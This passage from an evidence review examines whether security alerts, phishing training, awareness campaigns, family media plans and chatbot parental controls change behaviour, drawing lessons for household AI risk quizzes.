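The differences between wordings were much smaller than the gap between intention and behaviour. Across all four groups, 62.6% intended to change the password, but 27.2% said they had done so. Those who acted took a day and a half on average, so an alert probably has most of its effect within a few days.

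Many of the people who did nothing had sensible reasons. The average leak was five years old, and about three quarters of participants rated the account as unimportant. People who didn't act most often explained that they no longer used the account or did not think they had one. Some tried to reset the password but never got the confirmation email. Others protected themselves in another way, including 89 who deleted the account. A researcher who counts only changed passwords will record these people as failures.

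Reused passwords are more worrying, because a criminal who has one from an old games website can try it on the owner's email or bank account. People who knew they had used the leaked password elsewhere had three times the odds of intending to change it (odds ratio 3.01, 95% confidence interval 1.66 to 5.69). Two weeks later, they were no more likely than others to say they had changed it (0.97, 0.53 to 1.75). Almost half of all participants did not change the passwords on their other accounts.

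Every group in the experiment got an alert, so the results can show which wording worked better but not the effect of the alert itself. Everyone was also asked about their intentions, which may have prompted a few of them to act. The password changes are self-reported, and only 77 of the 319 people who reported one uploaded a screenshot of the confirmation email, even though they could earn an extra dollar by doing so. But earlier research that Zou and colleagues summarise gives similar figures. In one study, 26% of warnings about stolen logins led to a new password. In another, which used real password data, 33% of people with an account on a breached site changed their password, and only 13% did so within three months.

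An AI risk quiz can flag weaknesses that hardly matter to a family, just as a leaked-password alert can flag an old games account. If parents get a long list of equally urgent warnings, they can't tell which ones are safe to ignore, and they may ignore the one about their bank.

### Do frightening password messages last?

Researchers who study fear appeals for security have seldom followed people for longer than two weeks. In *Short-term and Long-term Effects of Fear Appeals*, Mwagwabi, McGill and Dixon (2018) gave internet users a persuasive message about password guidelines once and followed them over time. People who got the message chose significantly stronger passwords, but its effect on their intention to follow the guidelines was short-lived.

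Because a strong password is a one-off precaution, the loss of motivation matters only the next time the person opens an account. It makes sense for a family to finish as many one-off precautions as possible on the day it takes an AI quiz.

Fear, belief that strong passwords work, and confidence in managing them drove compliance in the password study. People's judgement of how likely and how serious an attack was did not predict it. Hameed and Arachchilage (2019), in *On the Impact of Perceived Vulnerability*, reviewed 38 earlier studies with 13,768 participants and concluded instead that people who feel vulnerable are more likely to adopt security measures. But all 38 were surveys, and most of the correlations they reported were below 0.3. Surveys also cannot show whether feeling vulnerable makes people install antivirus software or whether people who care about security both feel vulnerable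 and install it.

Frightening people may have harmful effects that a short study misses. In *Fear might motivate secure password choices in the short term*, frightening messages raised people's intentions to look after their passwords but also left them with largely negative feelings. The researchers warn that this could backfire later. That is a reasonable guess, but they collected data at only one point in time and so could not test it.

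Prompts shown while people are choosing a password look more promising. Virginia Tech's *Study: Interactive security prompts help promote more secure behavior online* (2023) describes a field experiment with 427 users of a desktop wallpaper website. As some of them typed a new password, a tool estimated how long an attacker would need to crack it and updated the estimate with every change. The university reports that interactive prompts led to more secure behaviour. The estimate is also a personal risk score, but people could improve it on the spot, so they had no time to forget their intention.

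### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Many employers combine phishing tests with embedded training, in which an employee who clicks on the fake link lands on a web page that explains the mistake. The idea is that people learn best just after getting something wrong. The best test of this is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre.

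Over eight monthly rounds in 2023, each employee got eight fake emails from a set of ten. The researchers assigned employees at random to one of five groups for the whole trial. Employees in the control group who clicked on a link saw only an error message. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw a training page. The training was either text to read or an exercise with questions, and it either gave general advice or discussed the email that had fooled them.

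Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. The researchers report the difference as 1.7 percentage points. Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). This effect is statistically significant but too small to protect a hospital from phishing.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday email in January and the Outlook email in December could easily credit its training for the drop in clicks. In research that compares the same employees before and after training, a drop from the baseline could therefore reflect better judgement or just easier emails.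 *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), for example, describes a company that sent staff one fake email a month through 2024 and used the January round, before any mandatory training, as its baseline.

One reason for the small effect is that few employees read the training. Employees left the page within ten seconds in more than half of the training sessions. The recorded time was zero in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the format, though some zeros may come from browsers that block the timer. Employees reached the end and confirmed it in 24% of sessions. People who had seen a training page before were as likely to finish as first-time viewers, so training fatigue does not explain the low completion rate.

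Embedded training also reaches only the people who click. Fewer than 10% did in the first month, so over 90% of the trained groups got no training that month. The 1.7 points are an average that includes many people who had not yet seen a training page, so the benefit for those who had may be larger.

#### Did any format work better?

None of the four formats was clearly the best. Their average click rates were between 11.9% and 12.2%, and their ranking changed from email to email.

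A difference appeared only among people who finished the training. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who were given it but didn't finish (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.90). People who completed the pages without questions did no better afterwards, and each extra page they completed went with 18.5% higher odds of clicking.

Employees were not randomly assigned to finish the exercises, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because careful people should also have done better after finishing the reading pages. Their argument is reasonable but not decisive, because employees had to answer every question to finish an exercise but could finish a page by scrolling to the bottom and pressing a button. Those who completed exercises may therefore have been more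 careful than those who completed pages. It is unknown whether requiring everyone to finish an exercise would help.

#### Annual training and the value of a clean record

Employees also had to complete a general security course once a year, on dates that depended on when they had joined. If the course protected people for a few months, those who had just taken it should have clicked less, but the odds of clicking were practically unchanged with each additional 30 days since the course (odds ratio 0.998, 0.996 to 1.000). This rules out a useful benefit that wears off over the year. The analysis could not detect a small permanent benefit, because every employee had to take the course and there was no untrained group for comparison.

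By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Across the whole trial, people clicked on about 13% of the emails. If the same people had fallen for every email, only about 13% would have clicked at least once. If clicking had been pure chance, about two thirds would have:

1 − 0.87⁸ ≈ 0.67

The figure is much closer to chance. Some people are more vulnerable than others, but most make a mistake eventually. Hundreds of employees avoided seven fake emails and then clicked on the eighth. A family that does well on a single quiz has even less reason to feel safe than those employees did, because it has not faced a realistic scam.

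### Employees who clicked more after training

An earlier study than the San Diego trial had a more alarming result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a logistics, finance and transport company for 15 months. Each employee received eight fake phishing emails. The company randomly assigned half of them to see a training page after falling for one. The page explained the clues they had missed and included a video and optional quizzes. The other half saw no training page.

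The employees with access to training did worse. They clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1% of emails, against 3,087 times, or 5.2%, in the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times against 2,155), and more of them clicked on two or more emails (801 against 647). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Lain and colleagues stress that they tested one way of delivering voluntary training, so the result does not show that training in general is ineffective.

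Their explanation is false reassurance. After the experiment, they sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees and got 151 complete answers. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought a security system had caught a real attack, when they had failed a test.

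This is one of the few pieces of evidence that a protective measure can make people feel safe and behave less safely, but it is weak. Most people who got the questionnaire did not return it, and only some of the 151 remembered the page. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether the people who felt safe were the ones who clicked again. A stronger test would measure how safe people feel soon after they see the page and compare that with how they respond to the next email.

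#### Later studies disagree

The table sets the Zurich result beside three later field studies. All of them measured clicks that a system recorded.

| Study | Employees | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, 2021 | 14,733 | Training page against no page, at random | Trained half clicked on about 0.9 points more emails |
| Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* | 4,554 | Training, a deterrent email or neither | Training helped somewhat, and the deterrent email helped at least as much |
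| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | Four training pages against an error message, at random | Trained groups clicked on 1.7 points fewer emails |
| Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* | 19,341 | Staff who had clicked against staff who had not, not at random | Clicking and seeing a training page raised the chance of the next click by 1.4 to 7.1 points |

In the 2024 study, some of the same Zurich researchers sent three fake emails over six weeks. Deterrent emails, which warned of consequences for failing again but contained no lessons, worked at least as well as the training. Lain and colleagues concluded that training helps by reminding people that phishing exists, which would explain how a training page can have an effect even when people close it within seconds. Making the most vulnerable employees complete the training did not help significantly, and neither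 did rewarding people for reporting suspicious emails. Training a day later worked about as well as training on the spot. In interviews, even employees who had fallen for several emails felt that the material taught them nothing new.

The 2026 study uses records from a large American university, where staff got up to 17 fake emails between 2016 and 2020. In the raw data, staff who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute most of that gap to stable differences between people, but they think the experience itself added 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. They call the likely mechanism emboldening, in which clicking seems safe because it led only to a friendly page. Staff who stayed on that page for at least 20 seconds were slightly more likely to click next time than those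 who closed it quickly.

Every member of staff who clicked saw a page, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking. The increase in repeat clicking almost disappeared among staff whose page explained the feelings or mental shortcuts the email had exploited and urged them to report suspicious messages. But the university used the pages about feelings only after emails that played on curiosity, and those emails led to less repeat clicking anyway. The finding is worth testing in a randomised trial but is weak evidence for redesigning a quiz.

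Older studies reported better results from training. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021) lists several small studies in which training improved performance, including one from 2008 in which 311 people did better a week after embedded training. Ho and colleagues suggest the results differ because volunteers in a laboratory may spend 15 minutes on training, while employees with work to do spend ten seconds. Many early studies also lacked an untrained group.

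The large randomised studies found small effects in both directions. They are strong evidence that training does not make an organisation safe, but they don't support the claim that it usually makes people careless.

### Help at the moment of decision

The largest effect in the 2021 Zurich study came not from training but from warnings that the company put above the fake emails for two thirds of the employees. People with no warning clicked 3,964 times, those with a short warning 1,427 times and those with a detailed one 1,289 times. A single sentence saying that the email looked suspicious cut clicks by 64%, and adding a list of reasons made no significant further difference.

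The warning reached people while they were deciding, so they did not have to remember anything, as they would after reading a training page. The study probably overstates the warning's benefit, because the company put warnings only on its own fake emails. A real filter would also mark some harmless messages, and people who see many false alarms learn to ignore them. Families can get similar help from a phone that marks a call as a suspected scam. A quiz taken months earlier cannot warn them during the call, but it could lead parents to turn such a feature on.

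### Why awareness campaigns fail

Bada, Sasse and Nurse (2019), in *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns*, drew on psychology to explain why public campaigns rarely change what people do. In their account, a person has to accept that the information is relevant, understand how to respond, and be willing to do so despite many other demands. Campaigns often supply only information, so people can answer questions about security correctly and still not act on their answers.

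Several features of campaigns make this worse. Experts give complicated, ambiguous advice, and people who can't follow it may give up on protecting themselves. Constant vigilance is tiring, and *security fatigue* sets in when precautions get in the way of what people are trying to do. Campaign websites keep repeating advice such as "use strong passwords", which makes users responsible for problems that companies should have solved in their products. Organisers often don't measure whether anything changed, or they count completing a course as secure behaviour.

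The phishing trials support much of this. Employees at UC San Diego Health clicked on phishing links as often after a compulsory course as before, and many people with leaked passwords could not follow the advice because the account no longer worked. The review also recommends continuous training with feedback, but this has less support because San Diego employees who completed more sessions did no better than those who completed fewer.

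Bada and colleagues also advise against frightening people, since fear could scare off those who would be hurt most by taking risks. The experiments on fear appeals suggest that this advice is too sweeping. The review relies on theory and earlier research and includes no trial of its own. Its four example campaigns, two British and two African, illustrate how messages differ between cultures, but it gives no figures on whether any of them worked.

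Parents' Corner, one of the African examples, advises parents that "friends must protect friends", while the British campaign Get Safe Online puts the responsibility on the individual. The African approach suits many AI risks better because people have to agree a safe word together, for example. Bada and colleagues also note that most official campaign sites lacked a telephone helpline for less skilled users, as does a web quiz that ends with a score.

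### From employees to families

The password experiment applies fairly directly to families. Its participants were ordinary adults dealing with their own accounts, and the recommended action was one task that took a few minutes. But they were paid and had to open all of the text before continuing. Parents at home can close the page, so the same alert would probably have less effect.

The phishing studies apply less well to household AI risks. Employees get dozens of emails a day and click when their attention slips, so Lain and colleagues regard phishing as a problem of attention rather than knowledge. Calls in a cloned voice are rare and take up the listener's whole attention. Short reminders might still help a family remember what it has agreed, but no phishing study tested that.

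Employers, unlike families, can also send a test every month, record who fails, filter incoming mail and pay people to deal with reports. In the Zurich company, employees kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months, and those told they had been right reported more. A relative can give the same feedback by saying "well spotted" when a grandparent forwards a strange message.

The belief that somebody else is dealing with the danger may carry over most easily from workplaces to households. Employees trusted their company's security team, and parents may trust a phone company, an app store or a chatbot's maker. A quiz that ends with a cheerful page could strengthen that trust without making anyone safer, particularly if the first result is good.

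Like the laboratory volunteers who did well in the older studies, families who choose to take an AI quiz will probably give it more than ten seconds, because it doesn't interrupt their work. But the parent who takes the quiz is often not the person a scammer or chatbot will reach. In the phishing tests, the person who failed saw the training page, but at home the child or grandparent at risk may never see the score.

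## Family media plans and online-safety questionnaires

A family media plan is a list of household rules about screens, such as no phones at dinner, which parents and children pick from a menu. Of the tools researchers have tested in a randomised trial, it is the most similar to a household AI risk assessment. In both, a family answers questions about its life online and gets tailored advice meant to change how parents and children use technology at home. But a plan gives no score or warning, so its trial measures the effect of questions and advice without feedback about risk.

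Some plans already cover AI. *When Screens Take Over Family Digital Media Plan* (2026), from the American campaign group Fairplay, asks families when AI is appropriate. Its suggested answers allow AI for getting ideas or playing but not for homework, and rule out "talking to chatbots or AI characters". The family also agrees on consequences for breaking the plan, such as a period without devices or a written report on a topic like sextortion, and everyone signs it.

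### The American Academy of Pediatrics' plan

The American Academy of Pediatrics used to advise families with children of any age to allow no more than two hours of screens a day. Critics found this blunt and inflexible (Moreno, Radesky and colleagues, *The Family Media Plan*, 2024). In 2016 the Academy launched a free web tool that let each family choose its own rules.

The tool led parents through categories such as screen-free zones and watching together. In each, they ticked the rules they wanted from a list that depended on the child's age. The Academy's current page for parents, *How to Make a Family Media Plan*, gives examples such as using one screen at a time and turning off autoplay. A separate calculator subtracted sleep, family meals and other activities from the day to show how little time most children have left for screens.

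To protect privacy, the first version did not let families enter names or save their choices. They could print the finished plan but not return to it online.

### A trial with 1,520 families

Megan Moreno, who later helped revise the plan, led the trial, reported in *Effect of a Family Media Use Plan on Media Rule Engagement Among Adolescents* (Moreno, Binger and colleagues, 2021). In April 2019, the researchers recruited 1,520 pairs of one parent and one child aged 12 to 17 through the survey platform Qualtrics. They randomly assigned each pair to the plan or a control group.

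According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Youth Health and Social Media*, parents and teenagers in both groups answered a survey about technology rules, technology use and health. The plan group also filled in the Academy's plan as part of the survey, while the control group had no extra task. Both groups answered a second survey in June or early July, roughly six to twelve weeks after the first.

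The main outcome was "media rule engagement", for which teenagers rated whether each rule from the plan was present or followed in their home. Asking the teenagers was a good choice, because parents have more reason to exaggerate how well their rules work. But the rating combines having a rule with keeping it, and a family can have a rule against phones in the bedroom that everybody ignores.

The plan made no detectable difference. The plan group scored 0.1 points lower than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.9 points higher. These points belong to the trial's own scale and mean little by themselves, but the width of the interval makes it possible to estimate the largest benefit in standard deviations. With two groups of 760 pairs:

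standard error = (0.9 + 1.1) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.51

standard deviation = 0.51 ÷ √(2 ÷ 760) ≈ 9.9

largest plausible benefit: d = 0.9 ÷ 9.9 ≈ 0.09

A d of 0.09 would mean that the average teenager in the plan group reported more rule engagement than about 54% of the control group. This upper limit is rough because it assumes that every pair answered the second survey. If only half did, the limit would be about 0.13. That is still well below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small effect, so the trial is good evidence against a worthwhile average benefit. The lower end of the interval similarly rules out a large average harm.

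Both groups answered questions about their rules, so any question–behaviour effect would have raised both groups' scores. The trial therefore measured the plan's effect beyond that of answering the questions. *Problematic Social Media Use Interventions for Mental Health Outcomes in Adolescents*, a review, reports that the trial also found no significant differences between the groups in the teenagers' sleep, physical activity or depression.

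The trial provides little evidence about longer periods. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2019), a website about clinical trials, the main outcome was the number of rules that families followed four months after the first survey. The published comparison is earlier but cleaner, because the control group received resources about young people and media after the second survey, which left no untreated group by four months.

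### Why the plan changed so little

The researchers concluded that the Academy should consider revising the plan. In their later article, Moreno and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result:

- Families filled in the plan online with nobody to help them, and a doctor's clinic might have been a better place to do it.
- Nobody reminded them about it afterwards.
- They could print the plan but not reopen it.
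- Families in both groups selected large numbers of rules, perhaps too many to remember or enforce.

No experiment has tested these explanations, which came from people who had worked on the tool. Some have support from other fields. The home safety programmes that reduced injuries usually sent someone to talk to parents, and a leaflet in the kitchen may have reminded North Dakotans to send in their radon tests.

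The large number of rules could explain the result in another way. If control families already had most of the rules on the list, the plan could add little. A family AI quiz could have the same problem if it mostly recommends things that careful parents already do.

Teenagers may be the hardest audience for media plans. An editorial published with the trial, summarised in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Do media plans impact teen media use*, pointed out that adolescents need screens for school and their social lives, and like to resist their parents' expectations. A plan might do more for families with younger children, but the trial included nobody under 12.

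The trial's participants joined through a survey, and parents who look for a media plan themselves are probably more eager to use one. The trial may therefore understate the benefit for eager parents, although they are also more likely to have rules already.

A smaller study of younger children suggests that a written agreement may do little to change the rules at home. *Effects of a Media Prevention Program on Media-Related Knowledge and Awareness* followed 84 children, mostly aged 9 or 10, who took part in a prevention programme, and 19 who did not. By the last survey, 80% of the programme group had a media use contract, compared with none of the others, and the programme group's knowledge scores had more than doubled. But the share with rules about films and series rose by only 11 percentage points in the programme group (66% to 77%), compared with 14 points in the comparison group (53%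 to 67%).

The comparison group was tiny and assignment wasn't random, so the study can't show that contracts are useless. It does show that rules can become more common in families that received nothing, perhaps because children get more devices as they grow older. Without a comparison group, the programme would have appeared to cause the whole increase in the programme group.

### A revised plan and two alternatives

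The Academy released a new version of the plan in 2022, with changes that follow from the explanations above. It urges families to choose only a few areas at each visit. They can save the plan in an account, reopen it on a phone and change it later. Each rule comes with reasons and practical tips, and the plan now includes goals for adults as well as children.

The Academy surveyed more than 200 parents before the revision, asking among other things how confident they felt about managing media after using the tool. But Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that research on the plan's effects lags behind. The earlier version had no measurable benefit when researchers tested it, and no trial of the new version appears to have followed. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) still recommends in its January 2026 policy statement that families make a media plan, which takes little effort.

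Several of the new features came from Faminum, a tool that the French government developed after talking to one of the plan's creators. Faminum works more like an AI quiz than the American plan does. Parents answer a questionnaire about their family's media habits, and an algorithm uses the answers to select recommendations. Parents choose up to eight of these for a poster, and can get tips through an app. The designers tried the tool with 100 families before launch.

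Researchers at Seattle Children's, an American hospital, are testing their Family Media Check-In, a web tool that helps parents and teenagers make decisions about screens together. If teenagers ignore rules because their parents imposed them, a plan they helped to write might last longer. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Using Shared Decision Making to Improve Family Media Use Planning* describes a pilot trial of 150 families with a child aged 11 to 17. Half get the tool straight away and half after the study ends. Families answer a survey about three weeks after the start and another two months later.

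According to the April 2026 update of its registry entry (Syfrah, 2023), the trial was still recruiting almost four years after it began and was expected to finish that August.

The trial mostly measures the early steps between taking a quiz and having a safer home. MedPath's *Using Shared Decision Making to Improve Family Media Use Planning* lists four main outcomes, all measured by questionnaire: how satisfied parents and teenagers are with their decisions, how uncertain they feel, how involved the teenager was, and how much the plan contains and how far the teenager engages with it. Only part of the last outcome concerns behaviour. Arguments about screens and the amount of screen use are lower on the list. This is reasonable for a pilot, but a good result would show that families liked deciding together, not whether they kept to their decisions.

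### My Family's Digital Toolkit

In Britain, the charity Internet Matters offers parents a questionnaire with tailored advice. Internet Matters' *My Family's Digital Toolkit* has seven questions and takes about eight minutes. Parents enter:

1. how many children they want advice for
2. the children's ages
3. whether any of a list of circumstances applies to them
4. what they mostly do online
5. which apps and platforms they use
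6. which online issues the parents want help with
7. which topics they would like to talk about with their children

Parents then get a pack with advice for each age, safety tips for the chosen apps, help with the chosen worries and recommended tools. They can send the pack to themselves and sign up for regular updates, which the Academy's first plan did not offer.

The toolkit's questions don't cover what the parent has already done. A father who set up every control on his daughter's phone last year will get the same pack as one who has never opened the settings, if their daughters are the same age and use the same apps. The pack therefore doesn't show either of them which step is missing. But because the toolkit gives no score, it avoids the risk of a good score falsely reassuring a parent.

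The toolkit also relies on parents to know which apps their children use and to choose the right concerns. A parent who has never heard of AI companions is unlikely to ask for advice about them.

### What "92% took positive action" means

*Because children deserve a safe digital world*, Internet Matters' impact report for 2024/25, states that 92% of parents took some positive action after visiting the charity's website. Half talked to their child about being safe, 44% reviewed the child's safety settings, and 41% set up parental controls on the child's device.

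Internet Matters' earlier *Impact report 2021* explains where such figures come from. Three times a year, a research agency surveys 2,000 parents of children aged 4 to 16 about the charity's resources and what they do differently as a result. The charity then reports the results for parents who had visited its website. The figure for 2021/22 was also 92%.

Four features of this method prevent the figure from showing that the website, let alone the toolkit, changed anyone's behaviour.

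Many people go to an online-safety website because they have already decided to do something. A mother who has just bought her son a games console may look up how to set its parental controls. She counts as a parent who acted after visiting, although she had decided to act beforehand. The website may have made the job easier, which is valuable, but it didn't cause all of what she did. Parents who found the site useless may also have forgotten visiting it, which would leave them out of the figure.

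The survey has no comparison group, so its results don't show how many visitors would have taken some action anyway. The website's effect is 7 percentage points if 85% would have, and zero if 92% would have.

Since "some form of positive action" covers so much, the share who would have acted anyway could well be high. If the three actions in the report were unrelated to each other, the share of parents who took at least one would be:

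1 − (0.50 × 0.56 × 0.59) ≈ 0.83

Even when no more than half of parents have taken any single action, 83% can have taken at least one. A few more items on the list would raise that share to 92%.

The survey relies on parents to report their own behaviour and judge what caused it. Some might count a brief reminder as talking about safety. To say what they do differently because of the resources, parents also have to imagine what they would have done without them, which few people can do accurately.

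The survey covers the whole website, which had 14 million visitors in the year, 3 million of them in Britain. A parent who read one article about TikTok counts as much as one who completed the toolkit, so the 92% is not specific to the questionnaire. The charity does give usage figures for another tool, a checklist it promoted in September 2024. About 36,000 parents visited the campaign page and 14,000 used the checklist, so roughly six in ten visitors dropped out at the first link in the chain.

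The best available comparison, though an imperfect one, is between the visitors and other parents. The table compares them on conversations about life online. The first three figures come from Internet Matters' 2024/25 report and the last from the government study discussed below.

| Who the parents are | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the Internet Matters website | Talked to their child about being safe after the visit | 50% |
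| Parents in general, in a campaign with Virgin Media O2 | Spoke to their children about online safety | 42% |
| Parents of neurodivergent young people interested in online games, UK and US | Talk regularly about being safe when gaming | 64% |
| British parents of children aged 8 to 14 | Have ever spoken to their child about their online experiences | 47.8% |

The questions and the children's ages differ, so the difference between rows can't be treated as an effect. But visitors to the website don't stand out. Half of them had a conversation that about four or five in ten parents report anyway, which makes the 92% seem much less remarkable.

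The trial of the family media plan shows how surveying only users can mislead. Families in both the plan group and the control group selected many rules. If the researchers had surveyed only the plan group, they could have correctly reported that families who completed the plan had many media rules. They needed the control group to see that the plan had not produced those rules.

Such surveys are common in online safety. *Safer Internet Day 2026 reaches over half of children and young people* (Cawthorne, 2026) reports on a UK awareness day with an AI theme. It found that 56% of young people and 37% of parents and carers had heard of the day, and the organisers then asked those people what had happened as a result. The two percentages are reasonable estimates of the day's reach, but the answers to the follow-up question have the same weaknesses as the 92%.

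Internet Matters can still learn from its survey, which found, for instance, that 98% of parents think the site offers high-quality and trustworthy information. A charity with a small budget can't run a randomised trial of every page. But a designer of AI quizzes would be wrong to read "92% took positive action" as a forecast of what a quiz will achieve.

### How rarely parents have the conversation

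Nearly all these tools and most guides to AI for families advise parents to talk to their children regularly. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned YouGov's *Media Literacy Parents' Study* (2026) to find out how many parents do. The online survey covered 1,105 parents in Great Britain with a child aged 8 to 14 and ran from 23 December 2025 to 4 January 2026.

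According to DSIT's *Media Literacy Parents' study*, 47.8% of parents had ever talked with their child about what the child experiences online. Almost half of those parents described the conversations as one-off or rare, so only about a quarter of all parents have them more often. The department infers that parents tend to react to problems instead of making these conversations a habit.

In an AI assessment, "talk to your child about chatbots" is a demanding recommendation because most parents would have to start something new and keep it up. Agreeing a safe word takes one conversation, whereas talking about chatbots has no obvious end and requires the parent to know what to ask.

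DSIT also stresses a gap in parents' knowledge, with 80% confident that they knew which platforms their child used but only 24% very confident about what the child saw there. Part of this gap comes from the wording, since "very confident" is a stricter standard than "confident". Parents may still know the names of the apps better than their content. If so, a questionnaire will get more reliable answers by asking parents which apps their children use than by asking what happens on them.

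Mothers were 8 percentage points more likely than fathers to be very confident about discussing online experiences, and children were more likely to confide in their mothers. A quiz that only the father completes may therefore miss much of what the family knows.

The survey also found that 61% of parents had not come across any online-safety resources, did not recall seeing them or did not know whether they had. The government's response is a central website with practical guidance, which 49% of parents rated as very useful. The website would help more parents find guidance. But in the family media plan trial, every family in one group saw the plan, and their teenagers reported no more engagement with the rules than the others.

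## Chatbot safety ratings and parental controls

A parent whose child uses a chatbot can now look up the product's safety rating, link accounts with the child, set limits and get an alert if a conversation turns dangerous. A household AI risk assessment could recommend any of these steps. But these steps only help parents who know their child uses a chatbot, and many don't.

### What parents know about their children's AI use

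In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents in France for Interface, a non-profit based in Berlin. According to EconoTimes' *French Parents Underestimate 11- and 12-Year-Olds’ Weekly Use of General-Purpose AI* (2026), 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT every week, but only 26% of parents thought their child did.

Most of the other 74% of parents were right, since 60% of the children did not use these tools every week. If the parents and children came from similar families and answered accurately, at least 14 of every 40 young users, or 35%, had a parent who didn't know. The share is higher if some parents wrongly thought their child used AI.

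Other surveys found similar gaps. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 parents and children in the United States and Australia. Of the children, 38% had used generative AI in the past week, but only 27% of parents thought their child had. In a Pew Research Center survey described in CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, and 51% of parents said their teenagers did. The last column of the table divides each gap by the children's figure, which gives the minimum share of child users whose parents were unaware of their use.

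| Who answered, and who paid | Question | Children | Parents | Users with an unaware parent, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, ages 11–12 (Interface) | General-purpose AI, weekly | 40% | 26% | 35% |
| France, ages 11–12 (Interface) | Any of four kinds of AI, weekly | 56% | 44% | 21% |
| France, ages 13–15 (Interface) | Any of four kinds of AI, weekly | 62% | 52% | 16% |
| France, ages 16–17 (Interface) | Any of four kinds of AI, weekly | 70% | 61% | 13% |
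| US and Australia, ages 10–17 (Disney and TikTok) | Generative AI, past week | 38% | 27% | 29% |
| US teenagers (Pew Research Center) | Chatbots | 64% | 51% | 20% |

The French survey covered four kinds of AI: general-purpose tools, voice assistants, AI companions and AI built into social media. Some of the gap may come from different ideas of what counts as AI, because a child can use a chatbot inside a social media app that the parent thinks of as a place to share photos. FOSI found that parents also underestimated how much their children scrolled and posted on social media, by 8 points each, and how much schoolwork they did online. Children have little reason to hide schoolwork, so parents' lack of awareness probably explains more of the gap than children's secrecy does.

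Parents also misjudge what children do with AI. Lisbon Council's *Youth Self-Report vs Parental Estimates of AI Use (2026)* charts a Common Sense Media survey of families in the European Union. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, 56% used AI to search for information, but only 39% of parents thought this was a main use. Parents overestimated its use for making images or videos (47%, against 27% of teenagers) and how often teenagers turned to it for companionship.

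A quiz that only a parent fills in will therefore start from a wrong answer in many homes. If it rates a family low-risk because the parent ticks "my child doesn't use chatbots", it will falsely reassure the parents who most need advice. Asking the child the same question would catch many of these errors and might also start a conversation about AI safety. In a US survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media (2026), more than four in ten said that no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about it.

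### Reading a product rating

Common Sense Media rates the risk of AI products as minimal, low, moderate, high or unacceptable. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, testers pose as curious, vulnerable or provocative teenagers and, where possible, use accounts with child protections turned on. The product's maker sees the findings before publication and can correct facts, but has no say over the rating.

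The reviewers judge each harm by its severity and likelihood. A severe harm counts as an unacceptable risk even if it is infrequent, and as a high risk if it is unlikely. A harm with limited consequences counts as a moderate risk at most, even if the reviewers expect it to happen. The overall rating is not the average of a product's scores on the eight principles, because strong privacy protections should not make up for dangerous advice about self-harm.

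An "unacceptable" rating means that the reviewers found a serious failure often enough to worry about a product with a huge number of young users. It does not mean that most children who use the product will come to harm, and a parent cannot judge from it how much danger a particular 15-year-old is in.

The rating can also be hard to act on. Common Sense Media wants teenagers to stay off ChatGPT for now. That is simple advice for a family whose children have never used it, but 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds in the organisation's 2026 census of young people's AI use mentioned using ChatGPT, more than any other consumer chatbot. For their parents, the rating raises threat appraisal and recommends a step that may lead to a long argument. Nobody appears to have tested whether parents who read a rating do anything differently.

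### Linking accounts and setting limits

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent has to link their own ChatGPT account to the teenager's, and either of them can send the invitation for the other to accept (eWeek, *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*). The parent can then set quiet hours when the chatbot is unavailable, and turn off voice conversations, image generation, memory of past chats and the use of chats to train OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's systems detect signs of a crisis, such as talk of suicide, the parent should get an alert. The teenager can end the link at any time, but the parent gets a message when this happens.

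In August 2026, OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Teenagers get these whether or not a parent has linked an account. Parents with linked accounts also got Study Hours, a daily period when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers, and they later got alerts about eating disorders.

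Few parents have used similar controls on other platforms. According to press reports, under 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and under 1% of minors on Snapchat and Discord did in 2024. No comparable figure for ChatGPT appears to be public.

Parents report much higher use when researchers ask them about devices. In the FOSI survey, 49% of families with smartphone access had parental controls on the phone, and 68% had at least one household rule about using it. The low and high figures measure different things, since a parent can set up a phone once but has to link accounts separately in every app. They also differ in reliability, because the low figures count accounts and the high ones are self-reported.

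### Why parents leave the controls alone

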